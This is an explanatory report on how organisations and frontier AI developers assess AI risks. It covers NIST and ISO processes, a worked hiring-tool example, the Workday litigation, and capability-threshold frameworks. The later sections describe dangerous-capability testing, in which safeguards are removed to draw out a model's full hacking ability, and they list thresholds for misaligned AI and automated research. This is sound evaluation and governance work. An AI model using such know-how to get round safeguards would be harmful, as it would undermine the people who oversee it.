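# How organisations assess the risks of AI systems, and how thorough the assessments are

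## What an AI risk assessment is and what makes one deep

AI risk assessment means identifying the harms an AI system could cause, estimating how likely and how severe they are, and judging whether the risk is acceptable. Employers, banks, hospitals and government agencies do it before they use an AI tool, and the companies that build the tools do it before they release them. Some do it because a law such as the EU's AI Act requires it, others because a customer, an insurer or their own policy does. The written result may be a two-page form or a report of several hundred pages, though an organisation can produce a long report after doing very little assessment work.

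In a hypothetical example, a retail chain is about to use a tool that ranks job applicants. The chain receives 20,000 applications a year, and its recruiters have time to read about a quarter of them. The tool will rank the CVs by comparing each one with the job posting, and the recruiters will read from the top. Before using it, the chain needs to know whether the tool ranks older applicants, women or disabled people below others who are equally qualified. It also needs to know whether highly ranked applicants tend to be better at the job, how recruiters will treat those ranked low, and where the CVs go once the vendor has them. Because recruiters have prejudices too, the chain needs a human baseline to compare the tool with. *Framing Risk* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the difficulty of setting such a baseline among the obstacles to measuring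 AI risk.

Courts are already hearing such disputes. Workday must face claims that its job-screening software unlawfully rejected applicants at other companies, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination part of one case, *Mobley v. Workday*, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). No court has yet found that the software discriminated against anyone.

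### The steps of an assessment

Most methods follow the same sequence, which also appears in ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's risk management guidelines for organisations of any size in any industry (ISO, 2018). The organisation identifies, analyses, evaluates and treats risks, then monitors what happens. Formally, only the first three steps are the risk assessment, but they have little purpose if nobody connects them to treatment and monitoring.

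**Identification** produces the list of things that could go wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science, describes two prominent methods. One is the risk taxonomy, a ready-made list of harm types that an assessor works through. The other is threat modelling, in which the assessor traces a path from cause to harm. For the retail chain, the path might start with the tool learning from past hires, most of whom were young. The tool could then pick up applicants' ages from the graduation years on their CVs and rank older applicants below the point where recruiters stop reading.

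**Analysis** attaches a likelihood and a severity to each item. NIST treats risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. Suppose 4,000 of the chain's applicants each year are over fifty. If the tool treats age groups alike, a quarter of them, or 1,000 people, will reach a recruiter. If it ranks them lower because of their age and only 15 percent get through, the number falls to 600. The severity, measured as a headcount, is the 400 people a year who miss out on a recruiter's review because of their age. The likelihood is the chance that the tool behaves this way on this chain's applicants. If the chain puts it at 30 percent, the expected loss is 0.3 × 400, or 120 applicants a year. A tool that was certain to exclude 120 people a year would have the same expected loss, but few managers would regard the two situations as equivalent, so it is worth keeping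 the likelihood and severity as well as their product.

Many organisations describe risks in words instead of numbers and place each one on a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against impact. ISO (2018) allows this because it defines "likelihood" as the chance of something happening, whether measured or judged, and whether expressed in figures or in general terms. An entry of "unlikely" may therefore be based on a month of testing or on a guess.

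Two competent assessors can rate the same tool differently just because they differ on whose harm to count. ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and in practice the objectives are usually the organisation's own. A chain that wants to fill vacancies cheaply and stay out of court may rate the ranking tool by the chance of a lawsuit. NIST counts harm to individuals, groups, communities, society and the environment as well as to organisations, so an assessor following NIST would count harm to the 400 applicants even if none of them sued.

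**Evaluation** compares the estimate with the risk tolerance, the most risk the organisation will accept. The chain might accept at most a 5 percent chance that more than 50 applicants a year lose a reading because of age. A 30 percent chance of losing 400 is far above that limit. NIST does not prescribe a tolerance. It leaves organisations to follow any limits that law or their sector sets, and otherwise to define a reasonable one themselves. Bengio and colleagues report that AI companies frequently set their tolerances implicitly, through policies and practices, and that no established mechanism exists for checking a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. If nobody wrote the limit down beforehand, the manager who wants the tool can decide what is tolerable after seeing the result.

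**Treatment** is whatever the organisation does to lower the risk. The chain could strip graduation years from CVs and have recruiters read a random sample of the low-ranked applications every week. Somebody then has to estimate the remaining risk, called the residual risk, because controls do not always have the effect that people assume, as ISO notes in its definition of a control. Say a new test brings the likelihood down to 10 percent, and the weekly samples would expose a fault within three months, which limits the loss to about 100 people. That is a great improvement but still outside the tolerance, so the chain has to add safeguards or leave the tool switched off. It could also loosen the tolerance, which is the cheapest option and the one an outsider should look for. NIST advises organisations to stop development and deployment safely when risks are unacceptable, until they can manage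 those risks. The applicants, who had no say in the tolerance, bear whatever residual risk the chain accepts.

**Monitoring** checks whether the estimates hold once the tool is in use. A practical guide from IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, recommends that companies that buy AI tools name an owner for each one and compare how employees use it with what the first assessment assumed. It also lists events that should trigger an unscheduled reassessment, including a model update, a new kind of input data, expansion into another jurisdiction, a security breach and outputs that look wrong. At the retail chain, the most likely trigger is probably a small change of habit, with recruiters who promised to treat the ranking as one input among several getting busy before Christmas and no longer opening anything below the first page.

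### Developer and deployer

The developer built the ranking tool, and the deployer, here the retail chain, uses it. A third organisation is often involved, since many vendors build their products on another company's general-purpose model. The risk of a model therefore has to be distinguished from the risk of a system in use. The model is the trained component, which can write code or compare a CV with a job posting. The system is the model together with the surrounding software, the settings, the input data and the people who act on the output. A developer can test a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, without knowing who will use it. But to estimate how many older applicants a ranking model will harm, an assessor has to know how far down the list the recruiters read.

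The two kinds of risk can differ greatly. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well as before on standard benchmarks. In another study, of more than 300,000 real medical interactions, models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers. A deployer relying only on benchmark scores would have missed both problems.

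Each party also lacks information that the other has. The developer knows what data it trained the model on, what went wrong during development and how the model performed in internal tests. Bengio and colleagues find that developers leave much of this undisclosed, partly for legitimate commercial reasons. The deployer knows its applicants, recruiters and vacancies. NIST observes that developers often have no information about how customers will use a system, while deployers may not realise that their use carries risks the developer never considered. Even when the two exchange results, they may have measured risk in different ways.

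The Workday case shows how this division can leave no one responsible for answering a question. In its filings of November 2026, as Bot Mutiny summarises them, Workday calls itself a software vendor that "made none of the decisions" the applicants challenge. It argues that two different companies built the three disputed features on different training data, that each customer switches them on and configures them, and that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject. It adds that the data the applicants obtained for the lawsuit does not contain ages, so their expert could not analyse age. These are one side's arguments, and a hearing is set for March 2027. But if Workday's description of the product is right, a test by the vendor alone would have missed each employer's settings, and a test by an employer alone would have missed the training data. To test for age bias, either would first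 have had to find out the applicants' ages.

### Who does the work inside an organisation

Large organisations commonly divide the work according to the Three Lines Model. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, issued the current version on 8 July 2026 as a *Statement of Position*. Mims (2026) sets out the roles in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*.

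The first line is management and the operating teams, who are responsible for the risk because they run the activity that creates it. At the retail chain, this is the head of recruitment, who wants the tool and will be accountable for it. At a developer, it would be the managers of research and product teams. The second line is specialists in risk, compliance, privacy or law, who advise, monitor and challenge the first line. A compliance officer who asks the head of recruitment where the figure of 10 percent came from is doing second-line work. The third line is internal audit, which examines whether the other two are doing their jobs. It makes no management decisions and reports to the board, so that executives cannot suppress its criticism of their work.

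The model has several weaknesses. The compliance officer sees mostly what the recruitment team chooses to show, and an internal auditor who has never tested an AI model may only be able to confirm that the form is complete. Some organisations have no internal audit function because, as the IIA acknowledges, no general rule requires one. In others, the head of internal audit also takes on second-line duties and needs safeguards against auditing their own work. The lines also do not always share what they know. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals in which 60 percent of organisations had barely or not yet begun to coordinate these functions, and only 9 percent reported a mature arrangement. The model is popular in banking and elsewhere, but good studies of whether it lowers risk are lacking.

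### Four tests of depth

An organisation can complete every step above, with all three lines in place, and still learn almost nothing. An assessment's depth, or thoroughness, depends on its coverage, evidence, independence and consequence.

Coverage concerns which systems the organisation assesses, and for which harms. The retail chain may have assessed the ranking tool in detail but not the chatbot that schedules interviews, or a feature that the vendor added in last month's update. It may have examined privacy carefully but never considered age discrimination. Gaps like these are easy to mistake for evidence of low risk. Bengio and colleagues warn that a failure to find risks does not mean the risks are low, particularly when the testers had limited access or resources, and NIST makes the same point about risks that nobody knows how to measure.

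The evidence in an assessment should support its ratings. A rating of "low" might rest on a sentence in the vendor's brochure, on the vendor's own test with another employer's applicants, or on a trial in which the chain ran 5,000 of its old applications through the tool and compared the ranks by age. The form would show the same rating in all three cases. Test results can also be unreliable. Bengio and colleagues note that many benchmarks don't measure the ability they are meant to measure. They also note that the results of red-teaming, in which a group attacks a system to find its weaknesses, vary with who is on the team, what instructions they have and how many attempts they make. A reader needs those details to judge how much confidence to place in a test that found no problems.

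An assessment's independence depends on who checks the work. A head of recruitment who has already promised a tool to the board is poorly placed to judge it. A compliance officer is somewhat better placed, internal audit better again, and an outside auditor may be better still, depending on who pays and what the auditor gets to see. Bengio and colleagues report that experts often consider an assessment more likely to find risks when it includes independent review, though this is a judgement rather than a measured effect. Outsiders bring insights that insiders miss, but they often have less access to the system, so an outsider who sees only a sales demonstration may well find less than an insider who can read the source code.

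An assessment has consequence if its findings can change a decision. The IAPP guide says that assessments are only as good as the organisation's response to them. Timing matters a great deal, because once the chain has signed a three-year contract and announced the launch, even an excellent assessment can change little beyond the tool's settings. The best sign of consequence is a record of tools that the organisation delayed, altered or turned down because of what an assessor found. If a company has assessed two hundred tools and refused none, it may have chosen its tools well, but more likely its assessments could never have stopped anything.

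People who work on AI risk disagree about what an adequate assessment needs. Some put the management process first, with named owners, written records and regular review. Formal management standards take this approach, as does NIST's framework with its four functions (govern, map, measure and manage). Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, rely heavily on tests for dangerous abilities. Their published frontier safety frameworks set thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards. Critics of that approach distinguish abilities from risks, and want developers to estimate the probability and severity of harm and compare the estimates with an explicit tolerance. Advocates of outside audit think none of these methods deserves much trust while organisations assess themselves. Others think assessment before release should be light and most of the effort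 should go into monitoring afterwards, because many harms only become visible once people are using the system.

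## The case for a sound management process

Standards bodies and corporate governance staff argue for a sound management process because AI has too many different uses for any single test to fit them all. A tool that ranks job applicants can keep a qualified person out of work, a hospital's scan reader can miss a tumour, and a chatbot that answers questions about printer manuals mostly wastes time when it goes wrong. Separate tests for each use would be hard to keep up to date, because vendors keep changing their products and customers find uses that nobody planned for. An outsider can still reasonably require every organisation to keep a list of its AI systems, name an owner for each, assess them by a written method, file the results and look again when something changes.

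The retail chain also knows its vacancies, applicants and recruiters better than any standards committee could, so it is well placed to choose the tests. But it may lack a method that gives consistent results. If the head of recruitment and the head of logistics mean different things by "likely" and "severe", the board cannot tell whether the CV tool or the warehouse cameras need attention first. A common method lets the board compare risks between departments and from one year to the next. It also outlasts the people who set it up, so when the one employee who understood the tool resigns, her successor can read why the chain bought it and what worried people at the time.

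### NIST's four functions

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) describes the framework as voluntary and "use-case agnostic", so any organisation can apply it to any AI system. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the framework's four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) into numbered outcomes. NIST does not intend these as a checklist, so organisations may choose among them and take them in almost any order.

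Govern covers what an organisation needs before it looks at any particular system. The organisation should have an inventory of its AI systems, written roles, trained staff, rules for suppliers' software and data, and a plan for retiring systems safely. Executives take responsibility for decisions about risk.

Map deals with one system in its setting. The retail chain would write down what the ranking tool is for, who will use it, what its limits are, how recruiters will oversee it and how much risk the chain tolerates. It would then list each impact, good or bad, and estimate its likelihood and magnitude, drawing on past uses, public incident reports and the views of people outside the project. By the end it should know enough to make an initial decision on whether to proceed, and it might conclude that hiring two more recruiters would solve the problem better than software.

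Under NIST's measure function, the organisation chooses metrics, starting with the most serious risks, and records any risk that it will not or cannot measure. It tests the system in conditions like those of actual use and brings in independent assessors, or at least internal experts who did not build the system. It also has to show that the residual risk is within its tolerance. Under the manage function, it acts on the results and keeps monitoring the system. NIST's options for a system with disappointing results include recalibrating it, reducing its impact and removing it from use.

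None of these outcomes sets a pass mark. On fairness, for example, NIST expects an organisation to evaluate bias and document the results, but lets it choose the measure and decide how much bias is too much. NIST left these choices open because it was writing one framework for every use. As a result, two companies can both follow the framework faithfully and hold their hiring tools to very different standards.

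In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the framework. In mid-2026 the framework's home page, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, still described the revision as under way. The 2023 text has a group of outcomes on workforce diversity and inclusion, so the order affects more than isolated phrases. NIST has also been adding detail for particular uses. It published a companion profile for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for one on critical infrastructure in April 2026. These additions suggest that a process general enough for everyone needs much more detail before it helps the person doing an assessment.

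### The ISO/IEC standards

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) address similar topics in three standards. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, so an outside body can certify that an organisation meets them. ISO/IEC 23894 offers guidance on risk management, and ISO/IEC 42005 offers guidance on impact assessment.

India adopted ISO/IEC 42001 word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). An organisation that follows it needs a written AI policy from top management, a defined scope, and criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. Its risk assessments must produce "consistent, valid and comparable results" when repeated. For each risk, the assessor considers the consequences for individuals and societies as well as for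 the organisation and, where applicable, how likely the risk realistically is.

The most distinctive document that 42001 requires is the statement of applicability. An annex lists 38 controls, such as keeping event logs while a system is in use, recording where data came from and giving people a way to report harm. The organisation compares its safeguards with the list and justifies in writing what it includes and leaves out. The retail chain might leave out the control on data preparation because the vendor trained the model. That may be a good reason, but because it is in writing, an auditor can ask how the chain knows that the vendor prepared the data properly. A designated manager must then approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risk. In March 2026 CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, approved the text of 42001, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), unchanged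 as a European standard.

ISO/IEC 23894, which CEN-CENELEC's *Information technology* (2024) reproduces for Europe, follows ISO 31000 clause by clause and adds advice about AI. For several items, the only entry is "No specific guidance beyond ISO 31000:2018", which supports the view that much of AI risk management is ordinary risk management. The additions include a documented inventory of where the organisation develops or uses AI, named individuals with the authority to deal with AI risks, and a suggested comparison between a new AI system and whatever it replaces, in this case recruiters who read CVs unaided.

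The newest of the three is 42005, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), published in May 2025. It describes how to set up impact assessments, from timing and responsibilities to approval and review, and includes an example template. The final draft, from January 2025, advises organisations to reassess a system before they make a significant change to it. A chain that follows this advice would hold back the vendor's update until someone had reassessed the system, which is stricter than noticing the update afterwards. More standards are on the way, including BSI's *BS EN 18228 AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft European standard published in May 2026.

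### From inventory to impact assessment

*AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (Berrick, 2024) describes how companies put all this into practice, based on a workshop, interviews and other meetings with more than 60 companies. Berrick wrote the report for the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit organisation with many corporate members. The companies took part anonymously, which may have made them franker, but the report still relies on what they said about themselves. It shows what a process looks like where one exists, but cannot show how common such processes are.

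The retail chain would first enter the ranking tool in its inventory. Several of Berrick's companies use a single intake point for every kind of risk review. A manager who wants a new tool fills in one request, and the privacy, security and AI reviewers all work from it. Other companies run separate reviews, and their project teams complain about answering the same question several times.

The next step is triage, when someone decides how much attention the tool needs. The draft of 42005 suggests using a short version of the impact assessment for this, and advises any organisation that saves full assessments for "high-risk" systems to define the term in writing. Berrick's companies consider, for example, whether a system affects access to education or finance, and whether it affects people with protected characteristics. The ranking tool gets the full assessment because it affects access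 to jobs, while the chatbot that schedules interviews gets the short one. Triage takes ten minutes and probably matters more than any later step, because a tool wrongly marked as low-risk may never be reviewed again.

The full impact assessment is a long questionnaire. According to Berrick, the team that wants the system usually answers it. For a bought-in hiring tool, that team is the human resources department. It must explain how the vendor trained the model, whether the data was sensitive, whether anyone tested for bias and with what result, and how people might use the tool in unintended ways. Human resources staff will not know most of this, so they ask the vendor, and many companies told Berrick that the work stalls at this point. The vendor's representative may be a salesperson who cannot answer technical questions. The vendor may regard the answers as trade secrets, or may never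 have received them from the company that built the underlying model. Berrick suggests asking fewer questions, finding someone at the vendor who can answer them and, if that fails, considering another product. Some companies also examine well-known vendors less closely. This saves time, but a vendor's being well known is poor evidence of how its tool will rank this chain's applicants.

Assessment forms vary in quality. In *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024), researchers at Nokia Bell Labs published their form with an account of how they made it, which few companies do. They worked with two compliance experts to sort relevant passages from the EU AI Act, NIST's framework and ISO 42001 into topics, then revised the template over five rounds with 14 AI practitioners and six compliance experts. To test it,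 they filled it in for an app that assists people in meetings, and asked eight practitioners and five compliance experts to compare the result with a report in the usual format. The reviewers found the new report more complete and its treatment of impacts broader.

That is useful evidence about whether people like a template and can find things in it, but it does not show that teams using the template discover more problems or build safer products than teams without it. Bogucka and colleagues acknowledge that designers of such templates rarely publish evaluations, so there is little evidence that the templates work, even though another team had counted 38 impact assessment methods by 2021. They also cite experiments in which students played organisational roles and filled in three templates. The template's design affected which risks the students perceived and whom they held responsible,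 so a company's choice of template partly determines its findings.

Canada's federal government also scores the answers. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) lists 13 sections, including ones on the reasons for automating a decision, data, consultation and privacy. Departments must complete the assessment for any system that makes or supports an administrative decision about a client (Government of Canada, 2025). The weighted score sets an impact level, which determines what else the department must do.

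The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* is a completed form for a system that helps officials sort and prioritise claims. The system scored 30 points for risk and 29 for mitigation on an older version of the questionnaire, and was rated Impact Level 1. That level required neither peer review nor notice. Fixed points make it harder for a department to decide that its own project is harmless just because it feels harmless. But they also give the department a reason to choose answers that keep the score low, since a low score exempts it from the outside review that might have caught a wrong answer. The form is on a public website, however, so anyone can read and dispute the answers.

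### The numbers for the ranking tool

Suppose the impact assessment form has a question about bias, and the vendor's answer is vague, so the chain tests the tool itself. It takes 900 past applications for store manager posts, 400 from women and 500 from men, and has the tool pick the 160 that recruiters would have time to read. The tool picks 60 women and 100 men. The selection rate is therefore 15 percent for women (60 ÷ 400) and 20 percent for men (100 ÷ 500). Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.75. In American employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 is customarily a warning sign (the four-fifths rule), so the difference needs an explanation.

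The ratio is simple to calculate, but it is easy to read too much into it. If the tool had picked three more women and three fewer men, the ratio would have been 0.81 and nobody would have raised an alarm. A tool that treated men and women alike would still produce a gap as large as the observed one by chance in roughly 5 percent of such trials. If the chain had tested only 90 applications, and 6 of 40 women and 10 of 50 men had advanced, the ratio would again have been 0.75, but chance would produce a gap like that more than half the time. A form that records the ratio but not the number of applicants therefore omits information that a reader needs to interpret it.

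The ratio also does not show whether the women in the sample were as well qualified as the men, or how the chain's recruiters would have chosen without the tool. If they had picked women at 0.6 times the rate for men, the tool would be an improvement but would still need work.

After the trial, the assessor scores the risk on a five-by-five grid of likelihood against severity. Unfair ranking of women gets a 4 for likelihood, because the trial result suggests it but doesn't prove it. It gets a 4 for severity, because people could lose a chance at a job and never learn why. The score is 4 × 4 = 16 out of 25, and this chain sends any score of 15 or more to a committee. A colleague who rated the severity as 3 would have scored the risk at 12, and the head of recruitment could then have approved the tool alone.

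### Committee, sign-off and monitoring

Berrick found that companies handle high-risk uses in different ways. Several have committees with members from legal, security, privacy, ethics and policy teams. Senior figures, potentially including the chief executive, may decide whether the riskiest projects go ahead. Some companies use a matrix of risk against benefit, so they treat a risky tool with a large benefit differently from a risky tool that saves someone an hour a week.

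The retail chain's committee asks why the tool ranks women lower. When pressed, the vendor says the tool marks down gaps in employment, which are more common among women who have raised children. The vendor switches that feature off and the chain repeats the trial. This time 68 women and 92 men advance, at rates of 17 and 18.4 percent, for a ratio of 0.92. The assessor lowers the likelihood from 4 to 2, which gives a new score of 8. The severity stays the same because losing a fair chance harms an applicant just as much when it happens less often.

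The committee approves the tool with conditions. Recruiters must read a random sample of low-ranked applications every week, and the human resources department must calculate the impact ratio every quarter. The vendor must give notice of updates so that the chain can repeat the trial before they take effect. Approval lapses after a year unless the committee renews it, and the head of recruitment accepts the residual risk in writing. Conditions like these provide most of the value of the process, because they require a particular person to do a particular thing by a certain date.

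Monitoring then shows whether the system performs in use as it did in the trial. Berrick gives the example of a chatbot that produces far fewer stereotypes in testing after the company adds safeguards, although the improvement may not carry over to real conversations. The ranking tool could likewise do worse than it did in the trial if next year's applicants differ from those in the old files. Many of the companies Berrick studied find it hard to tell whether they have brought a risk within acceptable limits, because some harms have no agreed measure and the setting keeps changing.

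### What a risk score hides

The grid is the weakest part of this process. It multiplies two ranks to give a number that looks like a measurement, but very different risks can get the same number. Suppose the chain defines its five severity levels as harm to 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 people, and its likelihood levels as yearly chances of about 0.5, 5, 20, 50 and 90 percent. Three of its risks might then look like this.

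| Risk | Likelihood × severity | Score | Expected number of people harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot gives some applicants the wrong interview time | 5 × 2 | 10 | 90% of 10 = 9 |
| A fault discards half of the year's applications | 2 × 5 | 10 | 5% of 10,000 = 500 |
| A security breach exposes 10,000 CVs | 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.5% of 10,000 = 50 |

The wrong interview times and the discarded applications tie at 10, although the expected number of people harmed differs by a factor of more than fifty. The security breach scores half as much as the wrong interview times, but the expected number harmed is over five times as high, so a manager who works down the list by score will deal with them in the wrong order. This happens because the ranks rise in equal steps from 1 to 5 while the harms they represent grow tenfold at each step, and multiplying the ranks loses that difference. Even the headcounts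 understate how much worse the breach is than the chatbot's errors, since an applicant can rebook an interview but cannot take back a CV that criminals have copied.

A governance officer would answer that the grid exists to sort a queue, and that a rough sort is better than none when two people have forty tools to assess. That defence is fair but incomplete. The worst errors are also easy to prevent. The chain can send every risk with a severity of 5 to the committee, whatever its likelihood, and can write the two numbers side by side without multiplying them. NIST and 42001 allow both changes, and neither requires a multiplied score. NIST asks for a likelihood and a magnitude for each impact, and under 42001, organisations can choose how they determine the level of risk.

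### Following the process without learning anything

A more serious objection is that an organisation can do everything described so far and learn nothing about its tool. Suppose the chain had never run the trial. The human resources department answers the question about bias with "vendor confirms compliance with equality law". The assessor enters 2 for likelihood and 4 for severity, the score of 8 falls below the committee's threshold, and the head of recruitment signs. The inventory is up to date, the form is complete and the residual risk has an owner, but nobody at the chain knows that the tool marks down women who took time off to raise children.

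ISO/IEC 42001 calls for valid results as well as consistent ones, so a demanding auditor could object. But consistency is much easier to check. An auditor can see in an afternoon that the chain filled in the same form in the same way for thirty tools. To find out whether the answers are true, someone would have to repeat the tests, or run them if nobody had done so before.

Pressure from leaders makes the problem worse. Berrick reports that risk managers who call a use of AI very risky may meet resistance, and that leaders may tell them to concentrate on managing the risk instead. The process then becomes a way to attach conditions to decisions already made. Many companies also use the assessments to protect themselves, for instance against the loss of trade secrets, which is legitimate but does not help the applicants.

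Supporters of the process reply that a record makes neglect visible. In the version of events without a trial, the chain has a dated form with a name on it and one vague sentence where a test result should be. Without the form, recruiters would be using the tool with no sign that anything was missing. NIST similarly advises organisations to write down the risks they will not or cannot measure, which gives the next person a list of what nobody has checked.

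The record also helps an organisation correct neglect. When something falls short of the requirements, 42001 requires the organisation to deal with the consequences, look for the cause, check whether the same fault exists elsewhere and review whether the remedy worked. Suppose an internal auditor at the chain notices the vague sentence, searches the other files and finds that fourteen of thirty tools have bias ratings based only on the vendor's word. The cause is a free-text box that accepts any answer. The chain replaces it with a table for selection rates and numbers of applicants, and reopens all fourteen assessments. A company that relied on each manager's good sense would have had no files to search and would have had to find the fourteen cases one at a time, probably through complaints.

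This is a good reply, and the main reason to want a process even where the first assessments are poor. But it depends on a reader who can recognise a weak answer and has the standing to reopen the matter. Under 42001 the organisation decides which outsiders may see an impact assessment, so a rejected applicant will seldom be that reader. Even a capable reader, who would notice an empty box, can't tell a guessed "2" from a tested one. The assessment form can show the difference with little extra work if it requires, next to every score, the result that supports it, the number of people in the test and the name of whoever ran it.

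## The case for capability tests with thresholds

The retail chain could test its ranking tool on 900 old applications. Frontier developers have no such records for the harms that worry them most, because nobody has ever used an AI model to start a pandemic. Any probability they estimated would be largely a guess. But they can test whether a model has the abilities needed to cause a catastrophe, and decide in advance which safeguards it must have once it does.

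Suppose a criminal gang with ordinary computer skills might use a model to break into hospital networks. The chance that it succeeds this way is the chance that it tries, times the chance that it gets past the developer's safeguards, times the chance that the model's help is then enough. The first two are very hard to estimate, because they depend on unknown people and on tricks that nobody has thought of yet. But if the third is close to zero, the product is too, so a developer that can show its model is incapable of the work doesn't need good estimates of the other two.

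Once a model is capable of the work, this argument no longer applies, and safety depends on the safeguards. Developers therefore match safeguards to capability levels. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic defined capability levels, listed the safeguards for each, and committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put them in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. With a rule like this, the developer sets the threshold before it knows how the next model will score or how much money a delay would cost. It also avoids expensive precautions for weaker models. If a model can't write a working cyberattack, there is little reason to guard its weights (the trained numbers that make up the model) against foreign intelligence services.

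### How a dangerous-capability test works

A test starts from a threat scenario, which sets out who might do harm, how, and what stops them at present. For example, a criminal gang may lack specialists who can find unknown flaws in well-defended software, so the developer should test whether the model can find them. Testing whether the model can write a convincing scam email would add little, because the gang can already do that.

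The developer can't test the model on a real hospital's network, so it needs a proxy task, a harmless exercise that takes the same skill. In this example, it builds 40 simulated networks and hides a file in each, and the model succeeds if it retrieves the file. Security people call this kind of exercise capture the flag. Proxies are always imperfect. A simulated network may be easier to attack than a hospital's because it has no staff to notice an intruder, but a time limit may make the task harder.

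The testers next try to draw out the model's full ability, a step called elicitation. They switch off the safeguards, because a thief or a clever user might get round them. In a single attempt with a plain instruction, the model breaks into 6 of the 40 networks, or 15 percent. The testers then give it hacking tools and have it reason step by step before acting, and it breaks into 14, or 35 percent. With ten attempts at each network, it breaks into 22, or 55 percent. If the model has a 10 percent chance of breaking into a particular network each time, its chance of doing so at least once in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. Repeated attempts matter a great deal when success is easy to recognise, as it is for an attacker breaking into a network. But someone who asks a model ten times for help with a laboratory procedure may not be able to tell the good answer from the nine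 bad ones.

A score of 55 percent means little without a human comparison. The developer hires security professionals and gives each two working days per network. They break into 24 of the 40 networks, or 60 percent. The model can therefore nearly do the work the gang could not find anyone to do.

A capability threshold usually describes what a model can do in the world, so somebody has to decide which test score corresponds to it. Anthropic did this for the ability to replace its own researchers. In a test called CoBench, a model has to find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, Anthropic thinks a model that could fully substitute for its research staff would score about 85 percent. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only by invitation, scored 50.3 percent, and an internal model called Model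 2 scored 62.8 percent. Anyone can check these scores against the answers, but the 85 percent figure is a judgement about what score would show that a model can replace researchers.

Developers also want a safety margin, because a test may miss some of a model's ability and the model may improve before the next test. In the example, the developer might treat 60 percent as the threshold but set the alarm at 45 percent. The model's score with full elicitation would trigger that alarm, but a developer that ran only the plain test would see a score of 15 percent and raise no alarm.

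The last step is that decision. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the company's highest threshold for cyberattacks. A model reaches that threshold if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, extended monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent, and arranged for government agencies and selected safety organisations to test it. OpenAI acted before it had shown that Astra had these capabilities, as a safety margin requires.

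### What the three frameworks require

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish frameworks of this kind, but they draw the lines in different places.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks with thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment |
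| Form of the thresholds | Four descriptions, two of them for weapons | "High" and "Critical" in each area | One or more "Critical Capability Levels" in each area |
| What follows | Planned safeguards and a published analysis of the risk | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, also during development | A response plan, and a safety case before general release |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Management, on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group | Company governance bodies |

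The first weapons threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) concerns known chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The second concerns new weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model instead of having to recruit one of the few hundred leading specialists.

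Anthropic's models cross the threshold for automated research if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. They also cross it if AI progress goes at double its usual rate, plausibly because of automation, and looks set to accelerate further. Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, their combined effect grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold in a normal year and 9 × 9 = 81-fold in two. A year would therefore need an 81-fold gain to count, not an 18-fold one. Anthropic has reworded this second condition twice in 2026 and concedes that it is difficult to put into practice. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows why the wording matters. METR, which evaluates AI models, thought it plausible that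 Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though Anthropic thought they had not.

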